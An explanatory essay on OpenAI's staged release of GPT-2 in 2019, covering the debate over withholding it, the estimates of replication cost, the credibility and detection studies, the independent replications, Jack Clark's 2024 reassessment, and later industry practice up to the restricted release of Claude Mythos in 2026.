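Most academics who worked on language models disliked OpenAI's decision. The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard (2019) summarized their complaint in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*. They thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it only to suggest otherwise. Howard, a co-founder of fast.ai, had helped develop some of the methods behind such models. He thought the critics had overlooked what mattered about the model, but he found it much harder to say whether OpenAI should release it.

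### Publicity, access and open science

Those who thought OpenAI was seeking publicity included Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also directed machine-learning research at Nvidia, and Mark Riedl, who studied story-writing programs at Georgia Tech. Shevlane quotes another researcher, who joked that GPT-2 must be dangerous because it had beaten the record on WikiText-103, a test built from Wikipedia articles, by 0.8 points of perplexity.

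Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, answered this kind of criticism in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*. He pointed instead to GPT-2's far larger gain on LAMBADA. Each side had picked a benchmark that suited its argument. The LAMBADA gain may overstate GPT-2's lead, because nobody had published a LAMBADA perplexity for Transformer-XL, which held the WikiText-103 record. Zelikman and Howard both conceded that the design was barely new, but said it still mattered to show what more data and computing power could do. Howard added that every layperson he had spoken to was amazed.

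It is hard to tell whether OpenAI withheld GPT-2 out of caution or for publicity. Shevlane points out that a laboratory that calls its model risky also implies that the model is powerful, so researchers who care about credit will hear a boast. Clark admitted that OpenAI had courted the press, but said it did so to get the harms discussed. OpenAI then had outsiders test the model and published results that made GPT-2 look less alarming, which is some evidence that the decision was not purely a publicity stunt.

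Matt Gardner, of the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, objected that journalists had seen the large model while outside researchers had not. OpenAI never fully answered this objection. From May it shared the larger models with partners, but it chose who they were, its contracts limited them to an agreed project, and its August report named only four. Other researchers had to wait for the public releases.

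They had a practical reason to object, because one paper cannot describe everything a model like GPT-2 can do, and the field normally finds out by having many people try it. Rowan Zellers, who led a team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute, told Shevlane that the biggest danger was not releasing such models, because nobody could then prepare defences before an adversary trained a better one. A doctoral student at Berkeley also favoured openness but said that trying out a public model shows whether people can misuse it, "and at that point, it's too late".

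Zelikman argued for withholding the model more because it could write short fake comments than because it could write long fake articles. People who had flooded an American regulator with fake support for ending net neutrality gave themselves away by using almost the same format each time. GPT-2 could write any number of different comments, each short enough to stay coherent. Zelikman expected somebody to publish an equivalent model within months, and admitted that governments and large companies could build their own. But he thought withholding GPT-2 would give lawmakers some time and let researchers debate publication while the stakes were still fairly low.

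He also quoted Nick Cammarata, an OpenAI employee who had commented on drafts of the announcement. Cammarata said that there had been much discussion inside and outside the company, and that people who initially favoured release tended to soften. Cammarata was sad that tinkerers could not build on GPT-2, but thought OpenAI had acted responsibly. This is the closest thing to a record of dissent within OpenAI, although Cammarata did not say whether the people who had favoured release were colleagues.

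### The argument that copying was easy

Withholding GPT-2 would achieve little if anyone could rebuild it in a few weeks. An assistant professor at New York University told the press that one person with enough computing power could do so in a month or two. Howard worked out a price. The first GPT had taken eight graphics processors a month to train, and GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters. He assumed that OpenAI's faster methods and the longer training it probably needed would cancel out, which left 80 processors for a month. Ten rented servers with eight processors each, at $7.34 an hour, would cost

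$$10 \times 7.34 \times 24 \times 30 \approx \$53{,}000$$

He rounded this to $50,000 and doubled it to allow for trial and error. A group willing to wait ten months could instead buy eight processors for about $20,000.

Howard therefore expected a delay of at least a couple of months, and he welcomed it. He did not want AI researchers to adopt a looser rule than responsible disclosure in computer security. But a price of $100,000 would stop many of the people who might build defences, without stopping a foreign power that wanted to sway an election. In the end Howard was undecided, because releasing the model would bring misuse sooner but withholding it would leave fewer defences.

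### From refusal to staged release

In May OpenAI announced a policy of "staged release", under which it would publish larger models one at a time and watch what happened between releases. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's main report on the episode, describes staged release as OpenAI's alternative to publishing everything in February. But the February announcement mentions no later releases, so the policy probably took shape during the spring.

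| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score out of 10 | Published with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | none reported | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 | Sample texts from all four models and a simple detector |
| 20 August | 774 million | 6.72 | Model contract for sharing with partners |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 | Stronger detector |

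In its May update, OpenAI said it had considered how easily people could get coherent text out of each size of model, how much human help the writing still needed, and how soon others were likely to publish an equivalent. It had also considered visible misuse, experts' guesses about hidden misuse, demonstrations such as its own fake-review generator, demand for beneficial uses, and outside advice. It gave no thresholds for these factors, so nobody could have predicted from them when the next model would come out.

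Competition clearly influenced the releases. OpenAI justified the May release partly by saying that many groups could already train a model of that size, and Cameron, the senior OpenAI employee whom Shevlane interviewed, admitted that the spread of similar models contributed to the final release. Larger models were in circulation by November, but OpenAI wrote that it had kept to its plan so that other developers would have a test case of a complete staged release. By then the schedule had more to do with publication norms than with restricting access to GPT-2.

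### Evidence on how dangerous GPT-2 was

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, OpenAI's partners at Cornell University, tested whether readers believed the model's writing. In one experiment, they had three sizes of GPT-2 each write 20 continuations of a New York Times article, and kept the three or four most readable from each. People judged the 355-million-parameter model's stories credible about 66% of the time. The two larger models scored around 75%, statistically similar to real articles. In August, OpenAI had quoted a wider gap from the same researchers, with 72% of one group finding GPT-2's stories credible, compared with 83% for real ones.

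Hand-picked texts show what a patient propagandist could achieve. Kreps and McCain's second experiment is a better test of large-scale spam, because a script removed texts with common faults and no human chose the best. The scores in the table combine readers' ratings of clarity, accuracy and believability. Many readers noticed mistakes but explained them away because the story was plausible. That supports OpenAI's fear that flawed text could still deceive people, although finding a story credible doesn't mean a reader will change their vote or share the story.

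OpenAI said in August that this research made it more cautious, and in November that it made it more inclined to publish, because the full model scored only 0.19 points above the model already available. The two statements are compatible, since the later one concerns only the extra harm from one more release. But this reasoning makes each release easier to justify once the previous one can't be undone. The earlier step from 355 million to 774 million parameters had raised the score by 0.65 points.

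Detecting GPT-2's text by machine was harder than OpenAI wanted. Solaiman and colleagues report that a simple detector, which looked at words and pairs of words, could tell the smallest model's writing from human writing 88% of the time, but the full model's only 74% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. OpenAI's best detector, built from another language model called RoBERTa, was right about 95% of the time.

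OpenAI thought that a detector in real use would need to be right 99.9 to 99.99% of the time. Suppose a website receives a million posts, and GPT-2 wrote 10,000 of them. A detector that is right 95% of the time about both kinds of post flags 9,500 of GPT-2's posts, but it also flags 49,500 human posts, so about five in six of the posts it flags are human. At 99.9%, it flags 9,990 of GPT-2's posts and 990 human posts.

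Short texts were even harder to detect. The best detector needed about 70 words to exceed 90% accuracy, which is more than many people write in a comment, so this research did little to ease Zelikman's worry about fake comments. A forger could also make detection harder by training GPT-2 further. When OpenAI used the original model to recognise its own writing, accuracy was 83 to 85%, but it fell to 76% on text from a version trained on Amazon reviews.

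Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained copies of GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and the copies produced propaganda that fitted each ideology. A detector caught only a small share of it but almost never flagged human writing, so an investigator who saw even one or two per cent of a network's posts flagged would have good reason to suspect a machine. This laboratory demonstration showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2, but it provided no evidence that any had done so.

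OpenAI looked for real cases of misuse by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. It found people discussing misuse, apparently because of the press coverage, but the discussion had declined by mid-May. Most of these people seemed to understand little about the technology. OpenAI saw a few explicit plans but no clear sharing of malicious code, and by November it had found "no strong evidence of misuse". It acknowledged that it could not see what skilled criminals or states were doing, and it knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

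This is decent evidence that the smaller models did little harm in 2019. It is much weaker evidence about the full model, because OpenAI had shared that model only with its partners while it was watching for misuse. Misuse might have been rare because GPT-2 was harmless, because few people had the full model, or because those who had it kept quiet.

### The people who copied it

Zellers and his colleagues showed how quickly a capable team could catch up. They started work on Grover, a family of similar models trained to write fake news, in April 2019 and published the results in late May. People rated Grover's propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda written by humans. The team withheld its largest model from the public, partly to avoid annoying other researchers, but gave it to academics who asked by email, after Zellers had looked up their names on Google. In September the team released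 the model to everyone, citing the other large models then available.

In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced that he had replicated the full GPT-2 and would publish his copy unless someone changed his mind. He had spent roughly 200 hours on it and used about $43,000 worth of free computing power from Google. He told Shevlane that OpenAI had made GPT-2 into "a myth", and that this made copying it more attractive to someone with a hacker's outlook.

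Clark and some of GPT-2's authors spoke to Leahy the next day. Clark described possible misuses in more detail than the announcement had, citing Russian disinformation during the annexation of Crimea. Leahy took the danger more seriously afterwards but still leaned towards publishing. Then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the safety of very advanced AI, made a different argument. He thought that laboratories would one day build far more dangerous systems and would need to be able to delay a release without other people rushing ahead of them or mocking them for it, though he did not think Leahy's model itself would do much harm. Leahy agreed at once and kept his model private. It later turned out to be much weaker than GPT-2, so publishing it would have changed little.

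On 20 August OpenAI noted that nobody had yet released a model of GPT-2's full size. Two days later Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, graduate students at Brown University, put one online under the title "We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too". On most tests it did slightly worse than the full GPT-2 and better than the 774-million-parameter version. They had used $500,000 worth of free computing from Google, but most of it went on ten training attempts, of which the first was the best. Gokaslan thought that a careful person willing to wait more than a month could do the job for under $10,000. Shevlane puts the normal cost at about $25,000 to $50,000, close to Howard's estimate. In September the software company Salesforce released CTRL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model that also let users choose a style, such as that of a conspiracy forum.

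The critics were right that copying GPT-2 was feasible, but a comparable model took just over six months to become public, longer than several of them had predicted. This was partly because people like Leahy and Zellers did not publish as soon as they could have. It is less clear whether the delay did any good. OpenAI and others used the time to study detection, but by November they still had no detector accurate enough to rely on.

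### Clark's reassessment in 2024

Five years later, in issue 375 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, Clark looked back at what OpenAI had got wrong. He wrote that every misuse OpenAI had listed had happened, but mostly with much better models that came out far later, and that the harm seemed less significant than he had expected. In his view, the most disruptive use of language models so far was filling the internet with poor writing to make money, which OpenAI had not listed.

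Clark thought that he and his colleagues were wrong to ask what an evil version of OpenAI would do with the model, because few groups had OpenAI's skill and resources. Misuse spread only when companies offered tools that anybody could use, such as ChatGPT. He also admitted that OpenAI had run too few experiments to support its warnings. It had said, for example, that people could use GPT-2 to impersonate others online, but it had not tested this. By contrast, he said, the comparison between real and synthetic news had given the debate some facts, though OpenAI reported those results only after it had decided to withhold the model.

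He suspected that the slow release had provoked people into making more copies, and named Grover, CTRL and the Brown students' model. Leahy's account supports him, and so does the title that Gokaslan and Cohen chose. But there were other motives. Zellers wanted to study defences, and Gokaslan told Shevlane that Google gave away computing power because successful projects advertised its chips. If OpenAI had published GPT-2 in February, fewer people would have replicated it, mainly because everyone could have downloaded the original.

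Clark's last argument was that nobody can control a technology that becomes more than a hundred times cheaper in five years. He cited an estimate that GPT-2 had cost about $50,000 to train in 2019, and calculated that the same job would cost about $250 in 2024. This is a strong argument against trying to keep such a model secret permanently. It is a weaker argument against the 2019 decision, since OpenAI had expected others to catch up and had asked only for time.

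The experience made Clark wary of using imagined risks to justify strict policies, such as licences for developing AI. He still supported the announcement's call for governments to monitor AI.

### Whether other laboratories followed

Clark's essay makes an unusually frank concession about the danger, but withholding GPT-2 could set a precedent even if it was a false alarm. Several companies followed OpenAI's lead in 2019. Hugging Face, which was then developing a chatbot, said it would not release a larger model until OpenAI did. One of its employees told Shevlane that doing otherwise would have been unfair, given how much the company had borrowed from GPT-2. The Israeli company AI21 Labs also matched OpenAI's schedule, out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about the question, although it believed they had exaggerated the risk of fake news. Restraint for these reasons is better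 evidence of a new norm than restraint out of fear of the model.

Nvidia withheld the weights of a model with 8.3 billion parameters, and in early 2020 Microsoft withheld those of a model with 17 billion. Cameron told Shevlane that Nvidia wanted to avoid bad press and that Microsoft was concerned about the risks of generated text. But Cameron had an interest in believing that OpenAI had changed the industry, and Shevlane could not get interviews with the Nvidia and Microsoft teams.

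In March 2019 OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group of companies and other organisations, held a dinner where researchers and managers discussed whether companies should check for malicious uses before publishing research. They did not agree. Salesforce consulted the Partnership before releasing CTRL, but published the model anyway and argued that self-regulation by researchers was not enough to prevent misuse. Shevlane judges the staged release a partial success.

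OpenAI's approach to GPT-2 did not become the usual method. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, companies instead came to test their models for dangers, add safeguards and then release them, often as an online service that let the company keep the weights. This differs considerably from the old habit of publishing everything at once, but GPT-2 was only one of many possible causes of the change. Another was commercial interest in keeping models private.

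In April 2026 Anthropic, which Dario Amodei leads, restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected partners. The Decoder compared the decision with the withholding of GPT-2 but noted that there was now concrete evidence of danger: Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic was releasing a model of the same class to the public. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the AI critic Gary Marcus described the routine as "Scare, hype, release" and pointed out that Amodei and Clark had also signed the GPT-2 announcement.
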